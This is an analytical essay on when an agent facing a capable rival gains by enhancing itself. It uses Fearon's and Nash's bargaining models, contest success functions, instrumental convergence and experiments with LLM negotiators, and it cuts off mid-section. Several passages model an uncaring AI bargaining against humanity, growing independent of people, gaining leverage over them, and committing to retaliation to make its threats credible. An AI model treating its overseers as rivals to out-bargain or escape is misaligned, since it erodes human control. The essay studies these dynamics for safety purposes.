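# Self-enhancement as a strategy for agents in conflict with capable rivals

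## The choice facing an agent that cannot align its rival

Self-enhancement is any step in which an agent uses resources to raise its own capability, meaning what it can bring about by its own efforts. A state that buys tanks enhances itself, and so does an AI system that rewrites its own code. It is harder to judge whether such a step is worthwhile when the agent faces a rival, a party whose goals conflict with its own. The agent might prefer to align the rival, meaning to make it reliably pursue goals the agent accepts, since they would then have little left to fight over, but often it can't. Game theory, bargaining theory and the economics of conflict all bear on what it should do instead.

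Call the agent A and the rival B. A has six broad options:

- enhance itself, so as to match B or at least narrow the gap;
- bargain from where it stands, on the terms its present capability will get;
- agree with B on mutual restraint, so that neither side arms or improves past some limit;
- make B depend on it, by supplying something B needs and cannot easily get elsewhere;
- attack early, before B grows any stronger;
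- withdraw, and give up whatever the two would have contested or traded.

A can combine several of these options, but each takes time and money away from the others. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein quotes the political scientist Jack Levy, who says that a declining state can build up its own power, find allies or come to terms with its rival. Levy argues that the faster the balance shifts, the less time the state has for any of the three, and the more likely it is to use force.

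### Three cases

The oldest case is international politics. No authority stands above states to enforce their agreements, so a weak state cannot simply rely on a stronger one's promises. The obvious response is to arm, but this can backfire. Political scientists call the problem a security dilemma when one state's efforts to make itself safer leave another less safe. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, describes the spiral that may follow, in which an insecure state adds arms and makes a second state so insecure that it attacks. Fearon does not think the spiral explains war by itself, because it leaves open why the two states failed to strike a deal first.

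Humans may face a similar choice with advanced AI. An AI system acquires its goals in training instead of having developers write them in directly, and it can acquire the wrong ones. Goldstein considers AI systems that have roughly human-level power, can anticipate what other agents will do, and have goals that conflict with humanity's. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, considers AI that is far more capable than people and asks what would keep people as well off as they were before AI. Neither argument requires a view about the inner life of machines, and Mohseni treats a system's preferences as a summary of what it reliably does.

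An AI system could also be the agent with the alignment problem. Suppose it can build a more capable version of itself, either as a separate system or by changing its own code. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that it may well decline, for much the same reasons that people fear AI more capable than themselves. This case is different because the rival, B, does not exist yet, and A's enhancement would create it. A might still go ahead if it also had to worry about an outside rival, such as another AI system or a government.

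### Payoffs, best responses and equilibria

In game theory, a payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a party by its own standards. A best response is the action that gives a party its highest payoff, given what the other party does. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which each party's action is a best response to the other's, so neither gains by changing its own action alone.

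Goldstein illustrates the terms with two sides already at war, each of which must decide whether to limit the war. Each cell below gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B wages total war | B wages limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **A wages total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **A wages limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

If A expects total war from B, it gets 0.1 by also waging total war and nothing by holding back. If it expects B to hold back, it gets 0.4 by holding back too and only 0.3 by waging total war. The same is true for B. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one with both sides at 0.1 and one with both at 0.4, and the payoffs alone do not determine which one the players reach. Each side's best choice depends on what it expects from the other, as it does in a decision to enhance.

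### Why a costly fight leaves room for a deal

In Fearon's model of bargaining before a war, A and B contest a prize worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability $p$ and B wins it with probability $1-p$. A loses $c_A$ by fighting and B loses $c_B$, both greater than zero. On average, A gets $p - c_A$ from a fight and B gets $1 - p - c_B$.

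Now suppose someone proposes a peaceful division that gives A a share $x$ and B the rest. A prefers it to fighting if $x$ is more than $p - c_A$. B prefers it if $1 - x$ is more than $1 - p - c_B$, which is the same as saying that $x$ is less than $p + c_B$. Every division between those two limits is better for both sides than war:

$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B$$

Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width, $c_A + c_B$, is the bargaining surplus, the total that the two sides save by not fighting. The disagreement point is what each party gets if they reach no agreement, which here is the expected result of a fight.

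In Fearon's example, two people can split 100 dollars, or each can pay 20 dollars to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 30 dollars to each of them on average (half of 100, less 20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than 30. Powell (2006) makes the general point that fighting shrinks the pie, so some way of dividing it beforehand would usually have left both sides with more.

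The result assumes that there is a true probability that A would win, even if the sides estimate it differently. It also assumes that neither side prefers an even chance of everything or nothing to a certain half. Finally, it assumes that the prize can be divided, or that the sides can compensate each other in some other way. Fearon finds none of these assumptions especially demanding, and in support of the third he points out that princes once bought, sold and partitioned land. He traces wars between rational states mainly to two other obstacles. States have private information about their own strength and reasons to misrepresent it, and they face commitment problems, in which a deal that both would like fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it.

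Goldstein uses a variant in which war destroys a fraction $d$ of the prize. A then expects $p(1-d)$ from fighting and B expects $(1-p)(1-d)$. These add up to $1-d$, so $d$ is again left to share. The main difference is that a party's expected loss now grows with its chance of winning, because the winner receives the damaged prize.

A bargain can be better for A than fighting and still leave A badly off. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.1 and a fight would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. The bargaining range then runs from 0 to 0.2, so A would rationally accept almost nothing. Mohseni makes a related distinction between the disagreement point and what he calls the no-interaction baseline, which is each party's situation without the other. If B can harm A, A's disagreement point may lie well below that baseline. The two can then reach a peaceful and efficient agreement that leaves A worse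 off than if they had never met.

This is why self-enhancement is appealing. If A could raise its chance of winning from 0.1 to 0.5, with the same costs of fighting, the range would rise to between 0.4 and 0.6. A's worst acceptable deal would then be twice as good as its best possible deal before. But the prize would still be worth 1, so everything A gained would come out of B's share.

### Four things called capability

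So far, enhancement has meant a better chance of winning, which is also how Goldstein defines power. "Capability" also covers at least three other things, which affect the bargain at different points.

| Sense | Where it enters | Example of an enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | $p$ | A better-trained army |
| Power to hurt | $c_B$, the cost A can impose on B | Missiles that can wreck B's ports but cannot take them |
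| Independence | What A keeps if cooperation with B stops | A domestic source of a fuel that A used to buy from B |
| Productivity | What A makes of each unit of the prize it holds | Higher crop yields |

An enhancement can raise one of these and leave the others roughly unchanged. The missiles may not improve A's chance of conquering B, but they raise $c_B$. This raises the top of the bargaining range, because B will now concede more to avoid a fight. The bottom of the range, the least A would accept, does not change. The new fuel supply doesn't strengthen A's army, but B can no longer threaten to cut A off.

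A and B each have their own degree of independence from the other. Mohseni measures an AI's independence from humans as the fraction of its productivity that it keeps when people no longer get what they need to continue supporting it, with 0 for full dependence and 1 for none. When A becomes less dependent on B, A becomes harder to coerce but gains no leverage over B. Leverage is the ability to withhold something the rival needs or to harm it, and A has it only while B remains dependent or vulnerable.

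Productivity is the sense of "more capable" closest to everyday talk about AI systems, but it can matter less than one would expect. Mohseni asks when an AI that does not care about people would still leave them as well off as before, purely in exchange for what they supply. The answer does not depend on the AI's output per unit of resources, because doubling that output doubles both what the AI gains by cooperating and what it could produce alone, leaving the comparison between them unchanged. It depends on how much the AI relies on people and how large a share of resources they need.

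Productivity does indirectly affect the power to hurt. Fearon and Mohseni both measure the losses from conflict relative to what a party stands to gain. If B learns to get ten times as much out of the same resources, the same damage from A matters a tenth as much to B, even though A's weapons have not changed. Mohseni expects more capable AI to become more independent and harder to hurt in this relative sense, but he states that these are assumptions, not results of his model. They are plausible, but anyone who says that a party has become "more capable" still has to specify in which respect.

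### Why usefulness for almost any goal does not settle the matter

A well-known argument seems to make the decision easy. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that advanced AI systems of almost any design will tend to improve themselves unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on that paper, explains that a system that makes its algorithms more efficient or learns faster performs better from then on, whatever its task. Omohundro thinks attempts to forbid self-improvement would fail because a capable system would treat any barrier as a problem to work around.

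Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalizes the idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence. Some intermediate aims improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. An agent that wants to count grains of sand and one that wants to cure diseases both do better if they reason well.

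Bostrom qualifies this claim in ways that people who cite it sometimes forget. Intelligence takes time, effort and storage, and an agent with reliable expert advice may need little of its own. He mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain. The qualification that matters most for rivals is in a footnote. In standard formal models, information never has negative value, since an agent can always ignore what it has learned. This result depends on several assumptions, including that other agents cannot see into the agent. If they can, knowing more can leave it worse off, because others may treat it differently once they can tell what it knows.

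The general claim has the same gap, because it describes one agent acting on a world that does not respond. A rival that sees A training can train too, or strike before A has finished.

Some invented numbers for the base model show how much this matters. Let A's chance of winning be 0.3 and let each side lose 0.1 by fighting, so that the bargaining range runs from 0.2 to 0.4. A can use 0.05 of its resources to raise its chance to 0.5. If B does nothing, the least A can expect rises from 0.2 to 0.35, after subtracting the resources used. If B matches the effort and restores the original odds, that minimum falls to 0.15. B may also attack before A grows stronger. Attacking then is worth 0.6 to B, which is also the most B could keep in any deal the stronger A would accept. The attack leaves A with an expected 0.15, and both sides lose the surplus that a deal would have saved. A would have done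 better without the enhancement if B either matches it or attacks.

An agent can also gain against a rival by changing its goals rather than its capability. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the example of an agent that gives itself a desire to retaliate even at a loss to itself, and then shows the rival this change. This makes the agent's threats believable without making it any stronger. Bostrom describes a friendlier version, in which an agent adopts keeping its promises as a final goal and lets others verify this so that they will deal with it.

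Bostrom acknowledges that strategic considerations complicate the case of an agent that may have powerful rivals, in ways nobody yet fully understands. He is most confident about an agent with fairly unbounded goals that could become the first superintelligence and gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Rivals' responses would soon stop mattering to that agent. Goldstein notes that the bargaining model does not apply to people who step on ant-hills, because the stronger side loses almost nothing in the conflict. In Fearon's terms, when the weaker side, A, has almost no chance of winning and can do almost no harm to B, the top of the bargaining range is close to zero, and B has no reason to offer A anything.

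## How capability changes what an agent gets from a bargain

The main argument for self-enhancement is that a better disagreement point for A raises the minimum offer A will accept from B. A's actual gain depends on where in the bargaining range the two sides settle, which the range alone doesn't determine.

### Nash's solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed the best-known answer in 1950. Write $d_A$ and $d_B$ for A's and B's disagreement payoffs. Nash's solution is the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over those payoffs. If A and B divide a prize worth 1, and each values it in proportion to its share, they choose A's share $x$ to maximize

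$$(x - d_A)(1 - x - d_B)$$

The two factors always add up to $1 - d_A - d_B$, the bargaining surplus. The product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so each side gets its disagreement payoff plus half of the surplus:

$$x = d_A + \frac{1 - d_A - d_B}{2}$$

Nash proved that an even split is the only rule that satisfies four conditions at once: the parties waste nothing, parties in identical positions get the same, the result does not depend on the units used to measure each party's payoff, and it does not depend on whether options the parties would have passed over are available.

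In the base model, where the disagreement point is a fight, $d_A = p - c_A$ and $d_B = 1 - p - c_B$. Substituting these gives

$$x = p + \frac{c_B - c_A}{2}$$

So A's share is its chance of winning plus half the difference between B's cost of fighting and its own.

Suppose A is weak, with $p = 0.2$, $c_A = 0.2$ and $c_B = 0.05$. A fight is worth 0 to A and 0.75 to B, and A gets 0.125 from the bargain. If A builds a better army and raises its chance of winning to 0.5, it gets 0.425. If it instead buys missiles, which leave $p$ at 0.2 but raise B's cost of fighting to 0.35, it gets 0.275, so being able to hurt B can partly make up for being unlikely to win.

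The army and the missiles both cut what B would get from a fight from 0.75 to 0.45. The army is worth more because it also raises what A would get, from 0 to 0.3, and half of that increase ends up in A's share. To do as well with missiles alone, A would have to raise B's cost to 0.65. (These figures leave out what the army and the missiles cost A to acquire.)

### Who gets the surplus

The even split is the most doubtful part of the formula. A common generalization gives A a fraction $w$ of the surplus, called its bargaining power:

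$$x = p - c_A + w(c_A + c_B)$$

Mohseni describes bargaining power as covering advantages not reflected in the disagreement point, such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to a position. At the extremes, one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) note in *Causes of War*, a survey of formal models, that the side receiving the offer then gets only the smallest share it prefers to war. Which side makes the offer therefore greatly affects how much each enhancement is worth to the weak A.

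| A's share | B makes the only offer | Even split of the surplus | A makes the only offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enhancement | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Better army ($p = 0.5$) | 0.3 | 0.425 | 0.55 |
| Missiles ($c_B = 0.35$) | 0 | 0.275 | 0.55 |

When B makes the only offer, the missiles gain A nothing, because B offers exactly what A would get from a fight and the missiles don't improve that. If A makes the offer instead, the missiles gain it as much as the army does. An agent with little bargaining power should therefore prioritize improving its own result in a fight over raising its rival's losses.

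Esteban and Sákovics (2008), in *A theory of agreements in the shadow of conflict*, object to treating bargaining power as separate from the disagreement point. They think the strength that would help a party in a fight also helps it in the talks. In their example, two siblings inherit 10 euros. If they went to court, one would expect to win 7 euros and the other 3, but their lawyers would cost 5 and 2, leaving them with 2 and 1. Nash's solution splits the 7 euros they save by agreeing equally between them, so they get 5.50 and 4.50.

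Esteban and Sákovics reason that the siblings should first agree that each gets at least what they would have left after going to court, 2 euros for the stronger and 1 for the weaker. That leaves 7 euros in dispute. A fight over those would again favor the stronger sibling, say by another 2 euros to 1, so the siblings can agree on those amounts too. Repeating the argument until nothing is left in dispute gives the stronger sibling 6.67 euros and the weaker 3.33.

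Now suppose the weaker sibling finds a better lawyer, and court would leave each of them with 1.50 euros. Both methods then give an even split. The better lawyer is worth 50 cents to the weaker sibling under Nash's solution and 1.67 euros under the alternative. But the same reasoning leaves the weak A with nothing, despite its missiles, if the losses from fighting shrink along with the amount in dispute. A's share is then proportional to what it would get from a fight, which is still nothing.

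The argument assumes that the siblings will keep to each partial settlement even if they later fight over the rest. This seems reasonable for siblings who have a court to enforce their settlements, but rivals with nobody to enforce their agreements may not keep to them.

### Choosing threats

In 1953 Nash published a second version of the theory, in which the disagreement point is itself a choice. Each side first commits to a threat that it must carry out if the talks fail, and then they bargain. The formula for an even split can be rewritten to show what a good threat is:

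$$x = \frac{1 + d_A - d_B}{2}$$

Only the difference between the two disagreement payoffs matters. A therefore benefits from a threat that would hurt A if it would hurt B more. If, instead of an ordinary fight, A can threaten one that lowers A's payoff by a further 0.1 and B's by a further 0.3, A's share rises by 0.1. B chooses its threats in the same way.

Once talks have failed, A would rather fight the ordinary war than carry out its threat, so B has no reason to concede anything to that threat. Shulman's agent solves this problem by giving itself a desire to retaliate and letting its rival see it. A state can also stake its reputation on a threat, but that is a weaker solution.

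Both sides can also commit to incompatible demands. In the demand game from Nash's 1953 theory, two sides simultaneously name the share they want. If the demands total no more than the prize, each side gets what it asked for. Otherwise, there is no deal. Baliga and Sjöström describe a more realistic game of this kind. Each side can spend resources on trying to commit to a larger share, for example by moving troops into disputed territory, but the attempt may fail. If only one side succeeds, the other concedes up to the point where it would be equally well off fighting. If both succeed, they go to war, although neither wanted to.

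In this game, war becomes more likely when both sides would lose more from it. A side facing a successful commitment then concedes more, which makes attempting a commitment more attractive. Suppose that two equally strong sides each hold half the prize, that an attempt succeeds half the time, and that each side privately knows its own loss from making an attempt, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. The game's formula then implies that increasing what each side loses in a war from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the chance of war from about 1 percent to about 7 percent. This calculation makes war worse for both sides, so it doesn't directly show what happens when only A learns to do more damage. But A would at least be more tempted to grab territory, which matters for anyone who wants missiles purely as a bargaining chip.

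### When a better alternative changes nothing

An agent can also try to strengthen its position by finding an alternative to the deal. Suppose A and B can make 100 dollars a day together, are equally patient, and split the money evenly. Another partner then offers A 30 dollars a day. If this offer counts as A's disagreement payoff, Nash's solution gives A 30 dollars plus half of the remaining 70, or 65 dollars.

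Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, call this a naive way to treat outside options. If A left, it would give up 50 dollars to get 30, so B can ignore the threat. According to their strategic analysis, an outside option affects the deal only if a party would really take it. If the other partner offered A 60 dollars, B would have to match it, but A would then get 60 rather than the 80 that the naive calculation implies. On this analysis, any effort A puts into raising its outside option from nothing to 50 dollars is wasted.

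Binmore and his colleagues ran a bargaining experiment to compare the two predictions, and theirs performed well against the conventional one. In a later experiment, Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied the players' outside options, their patience, the risk that the game would end early, and who moved first. The results largely contradicted the game-theoretic predictions, and the players often wasted part of what they could have shared. Players without an outside option demanded more than they should have, and players with one seemed to expect this. Still, where the theory predicted a larger difference between two situations, behavior tended to differ more too. The theory therefore seems more reliable for predicting the direction of an effect than its size.

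It is unclear whether the base model should treat a fight as a disagreement point or an outside option. If fighting starts whenever talks break down, it is the disagreement point and the share formula applies. But two states that fail to agree often carry on as before until one decides to attack, which makes war more like an outside option.

Suppose the weak A holds 0.125 of the prize while talks continue. If it raises its chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.3, war is worth 0.1 to it. A would still rather keep its 0.125, so B need not concede anything, whereas under the share formula A would have gained another 0.1. If A raises its chance to 0.5, war is worth 0.3, and B has to raise A's share to 0.3, which is less than the 0.425 in the earlier calculation. A modest enhancement may therefore gain A nothing, and a large one may gain it less than the formula suggests.

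Enhancements that help A during a deadlock do not have this problem. A domestic fuel supply makes A better off every day without an agreement, whether or not A would break off the talks. A blockade also avoids the problem, because it hurts B for as long as B holds out.

### What a weaker party can secure by leverage alone

A weaker party may be satisfied if it ends up no worse off than it was before its rival appeared. Mohseni works out how much leverage humans would need to secure this from an uncaring AI.

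Let $x_h$ be the share of resources that humans need to be as well off as they were before AI. Let $\theta$ be the AI's independence, the fraction of its productivity that it keeps without human cooperation, and let $\gamma$ be the damage humans can do if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the AI's full potential output. If the AI gives humans a share $x$, it keeps $1 - x$ of its potential output. If it refuses, it gets $\theta - \gamma$. It will therefore agree only to shares smaller than $1 - \theta + \gamma$, and humans can keep their old position only if

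$$x_h < (1 - \theta) + \gamma$$

The first term on the right is the AI's dependence on humans, and the second is the damage they can do to it. In several of Mohseni's calculations, AI makes people three times as productive with whatever resources they have, so they need a third of the total. An AI that would lose half of its output without people is better off giving them that third than doing without them. An AI that would lose only a fifth is not, unless people could also destroy more than about 13 percent of what it could produce.

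The two kinds of leverage are not equally safe for humans to rely on. If humans have only the power to hurt the AI, it makes concessions to prevent damage and would be better off if they did not exist. If their only leverage is that the AI depends on them, they lose it when the dependence ends. Mohseni gives the example of horses and mules in the United States, whose population mostly disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

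Enough leverage makes an acceptable deal possible but doesn't guarantee that humans get it. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power gives people only enough to keep them working, or what they would have without a deal if that is more. Either may be less than they had before. Mohseni tested this by solving the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters, with no power to hurt. In 62 percent of them, some deal would have left both humans and an uncaring AI better off than they would be without each other. The bargain produced such a deal in only 37 percent, and the AI's bargaining power accounts for the difference. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities of real-world outcomes.

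Once humans have no leverage, they depend on the AI caring about them. Mohseni measures its alignment by $\alpha$, the weight it puts on human welfare, with $1 - \alpha$ on its own goal. Write $\kappa$ for what the AI can achieve per unit of resources and $b_H$ for human welfare before AI. For a fully independent AI, the alignment required is at least

$$\frac{\kappa x_h}{\kappa x_h + b_H}$$

In Mohseni's units, $b_H$ is about 0.63. If humans need a third of the resources, the minimum amount the AI must care about people to leave them that share is about 0.35 when $\kappa$ is 1, 0.84 when it is 10 and 0.98 when it is 100. The minimum rises because a more capable AI gives up more of its own goal by leaving resources to people.

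This result depends heavily on an assumption Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that as AI becomes more capable, it gets ever more value from an extra unit of resources compared with what humans would get from it. In cases where the AI was very independent, had most of the bargaining power and could do humans a lot of harm, the median alignment required was 0.98 if the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability and 0.51 if it didn't. Even 0.51 is demanding for a system whose goals nobody chose directly, but it is much less demanding than 0.98.

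### Why useful suppliers can still lose

Being useful to a rival doesn't give a party leverage if the rival can get the same thing from someone else. Suppose an AI depends completely on some kind of human labor, and several identical groups of people can supply it. The groups will undercut each other until the one that wins the contract gets only what it would have had without a deal, however much the AI needs the work. Competition among several AIs for human partners raises the human share, but never above the AI's dependence $1 - \theta$.

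A group that controls something irreplaceable does much better. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 percent of the population controls the computing power on which the AI depends. Even if the AI has no alignment, this group stays above its old standard of living until the AI is 92 percent independent. When the AI is only half independent, everyone else needs it to have an alignment of 0.81 to do the same. Much of this contrast comes from assuming that the majority has less bargaining power and would suffer more in a conflict. If the majority matched the smaller group in both respects, it would also need no alignment when the AI is half independent. The assumption about bargaining power seems fair if members of the majority can replace one another, as the undercutting result suggests.

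If every worker takes the same drug or uses the same software, each becomes more productive but remains as replaceable as before. The added productivity still helps them, because people who can do more with the same resources need a smaller share of them to be as well off as they were.

Mohseni proves that, in the model, humans need leverage or care to keep their old position, but not that they will lose their leverage. He assumes that AI will become more independent and harder to hurt, that its bargaining power will grow, and that humans will have more to lose from a conflict. The last assumption could fail even if the others hold. As he acknowledges, an AI that wants nothing humans have can leave them alone, and then they lose nothing when bargaining breaks down.

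### When stronger and weaker AI agents negotiate

Several experiments have had stronger language models bargain with weaker ones. In most of them, both agents have equally good alternatives if they fail to agree, so a stronger model can gain only by bargaining better, which means a larger $w$ in the share formula.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had AI agents haggle over real products, including electronics, cars and houses. The seller's agent knew the wholesale price and the buyer's agent had a budget. The researchers compared 39 deals that every pairing had completed, with DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and three weaker ones against it. Weak buyers paid 1 to 2 percent more than a strong buyer, and weak sellers took in 7 to 14 percent less than a strong seller. Some weaker buyers also made the mistake of revealing their budget, then paid more than the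 list price because the seller had raised its price to match the budget.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) used a harder game. A buyer and a seller bargain over both a quantity and a payment, the buyer knows more about demand, and delay reduces the value of a deal. The study paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini. The figures are the buyer's share of the surplus.

| | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5-mini sells |
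|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 buys** | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| **GPT-5-mini buys** | 35.2% | 41.9% |

GPT-5.2, the stronger model, did better in both roles, but again the choice of seller mattered more than the choice of buyer. GPT-5.2 made an average profit of 931 dollars selling to the weaker model, which made 680 dollars when the roles were reversed. GPT-5.2 earned more partly because it held out longer.

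How quickly delay reduced each side's payoff affected the split more than the choice of model did. The researchers told both agents these rates, and buyers got about 67 percent of the surplus when delay hurt the seller more, but 26 percent when it hurt the buyer more. More capable models also did not always get the larger share against models from other companies. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's most capable model in the study, kept only 27 percent of the surplus when selling to top models from OpenAI and Google.

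Liang and Xu conclude from their main experiment that capability increases the value a bargain creates, while patience determines how that value is divided. But each model negotiated against a copy of itself, so the experiment could not show whether being more capable than a rival wins a larger share. The claim that capability creates value is better supported. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19 percent of negotiations, and the strongest never did. For an agent that makes such mistakes, avoiding them may be the most valuable part of an enhancement, and it does not have to come at the rival's expense.

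*Project Deal* (2026), an experiment by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had AI agents trade people's real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and gave each an agent with 100 dollars to spend. The agents then traded in four parallel markets without human involvement, and one of these markets determined the real exchanges. In two of the markets, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5.

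Opus agents completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, and the average price was about $20. The same broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect. The estimates of Opus's price advantage may be somewhat too high, because agents chose their own trades and Opus may have found better opportunities.

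The people with weaker agents don't seem to have noticed the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. The sample is too small to rule out that some could tell the difference. They were also judging bundles of cheap second-hand goods without knowing which model had represented them, so a difference of a few dollars was unlikely to stand out. Still, a party that can't tell it is getting worse deals has no reason to look for a better negotiator.

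None of this tests the central claim of bargaining theory, that a party with a better disagreement point or outside option gets a better deal. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) comes closer. It varied the quality of each agent's alternative and the time pressure on each agent, and the models largely ignored both. Sellers in a weak position still opened with very high prices, and agents conceded more when they were strong than when they were weak, the opposite of what one would expect. Similarly, *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that agents could mostly work out what the other side wanted but didn't use this to plan a series of concessions. If A uses a negotiator like these, improving its alternative may not change the deal it gets.

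## What it costs to match a rival

The share formula shows how much a better chance of winning is worth to A, but it treats that chance as if A alone controlled it. If A trains more soldiers, B can too, so A's chance of winning depends on both decisions. Economists study this problem with contest models, in which each side spends resources on effort and the two efforts together determine the odds.

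### From effort to a chance of winning

A contest success function is a formula that turns each side's effort into its chance of winning. The most common one depends on the ratio of the two efforts. If A exerts effort $e_A$ and B exerts $e_B$, A wins with probability

$$p = \frac{e_A^m}{e_A^m + e_B^m}$$

The exponent $m$ measures how decisive the contest is, meaning how strongly an advantage in effort raises the chance of winning. Hirshleifer (1989) calls it the mass effect parameter in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*. If A exerts twice as much effort as B, A wins 59 percent of the time when $m$ is 0.5, 67 percent when $m$ is 1 and 89 percent when $m$ is 3. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya interpret a low exponent as noise in *Contest Functions*. When $m$ is near zero, effort hardly affects who wins. As $m$ grows without limit, the probability that the side exerting more effort wins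 approaches 1.

Effort can mean soldiers, lawyers' hours or advertising, and it may cost one side more than the other. In *Bargaining and Conflict with Up-front Investments*, Schaller and Skaperdas (2019) point out that earlier investments work like a reduction in the cost of each unit of effort. This is a convenient way to model self-enhancement, with A paying something now so that each unit of effort costs A less afterwards.

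### The simplest contest

Let the prize be worth 1 and let decisiveness be 1. Each unit of effort costs A an amount $a$ and costs B an amount $b$. A chooses its effort to maximize its chance of winning minus what it spends:

$$\frac{e_A}{e_A + e_B} - a\,e_A$$

It keeps adding effort until one more unit would cost as much as it adds to the chance of winning. B does the same, which gives two conditions:

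$$\frac{e_B}{(e_A+e_B)^2} = a \qquad \frac{e_A}{(e_A+e_B)^2} = b$$

Dividing the second by the first shows that $e_A/e_B = b/a$, so A wins with probability $b/(a+b)$. Adding them shows that total effort is $1/(a+b)$. It follows that each side spends $ab/(a+b)^2$. The two spend the same amount, but the side with cheaper effort gets more for it. Subtracting A's spending from its chance of winning leaves

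$$\left(\frac{b}{a+b}\right)^2$$

So A's net payoff is the square of its chance of winning. Suppose a unit of effort initially costs A four times as much as it costs B, and an enhancement would lower A's cost to B's.

| | A's chance of winning | Each side spends | A nets | B nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ($a = 4$, $b = 1$) | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| After ($a = 1$, $b = 1$) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

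A gains 0.21, so it should pay no more than that for the enhancement. B loses 0.39. B's loss exceeds A's gain by 0.18 because the two sides' combined spending on effort, which is wasted, rises from 0.32 of the prize to 0.50. If A pays 0.20 to catch up, it ends up 0.01 better off, and the two sides together end up 0.38 worse off.

B's response to the enhancement cuts A's gain by about a third. Before the enhancement, B exerts 0.16 units of effort. If B stayed at that level, A would raise its own effort to 0.24, win 60 percent of the time and net 0.36, a gain of 0.32. B instead raises its effort to 0.25.

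B tries hardest when the two are equal, just as A catches up. If A's cost kept falling, from 1 to 0.25, B's effort would drop back to 0.16, because B would have less to gain by keeping up. Schaller and Skaperdas find that fighting effort also peaks at equal strength in a more complicated model.

### When the rival can enhance itself too

B can also respond by lowering its own costs. Only the ratio of $a$ to $b$ affects the result, so if B's cost falls in the same proportion as A's, the result returns to what it was before, but each side is worse off by the resources it used to lower its cost.

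A may not even get that far. Suppose each side can pay 0.1 for an enhancement that cuts its cost of effort to a quarter. B gains 0.25 from the enhancement if A does not buy it and 0.39 if A does, so B buys it either way. Once B has it, A would gain less than 0.04 from buying it too, so A does not buy and nets almost nothing. The gap between them widens even though both could buy the same technology at the same price.

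In Schaller and Skaperdas's model, both sides first invest and then choose how hard to fight. Suppose that fighting costs side A four times as much as it costs side B, that investment costs them the same, and that each side's strength is its fighting effort multiplied by the square root of its investment. If neither side could invest, A would win 20 percent of the time. When both can, B invests 16 times as much as A, and A wins only 6 percent of the time. A has little reason to invest in a fight it will probably lose, and investing little makes it even more likely to lose.

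### Closing only part of the gap

An agent may be unable to catch up completely. The benefit of closing part of the gap depends on decisiveness, $m$. When $m$ is not too high, A's chance of winning is $p = b^m/(a^m+b^m)$, and each side spends $m\,p(1-p)$. The table shows A's net payoff when B's cost is 1. The last column is the limiting case in which the side with the greater effort always wins.

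| A's cost of effort | $m = 0.5$ | $m = 1$ | Greater effort always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

In the noisiest of these contests, A does fairly well from the start, and catching up is worth only 0.15. Halving its cost gets A almost half of the gain from catching up, compared with about a third when $m$ is 1.

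When the greater effort always wins, A gets nothing from an enhancement unless it overtakes B. A will never exert effort that costs it more than the prize is worth, so B can always win by going slightly above that limit. As A's cost of effort falls from 4 to 1, B has to exert more effort to exceed A's limit. B's payoff falls from 0.75 to 0, but A gains nothing. These figures are averages because both sides have to vary their effort unpredictably in such a contest. An agent that can afford only a partial enhancement should therefore want to know how decisive the conflict will be. If it is highly decisive, the enhancement may only reduce the rival's payoff without benefiting the agent.

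Hirshleifer doubts that the ratio formula suits every conflict. In the ratio formula, a side that exerts no effort loses everything to a rival that exerts any at all, so neither peace without arms nor surrender can be an equilibrium. Both do sometimes happen. He proposes an alternative that depends on the difference between the efforts:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,k(e_B - e_A)}}$$

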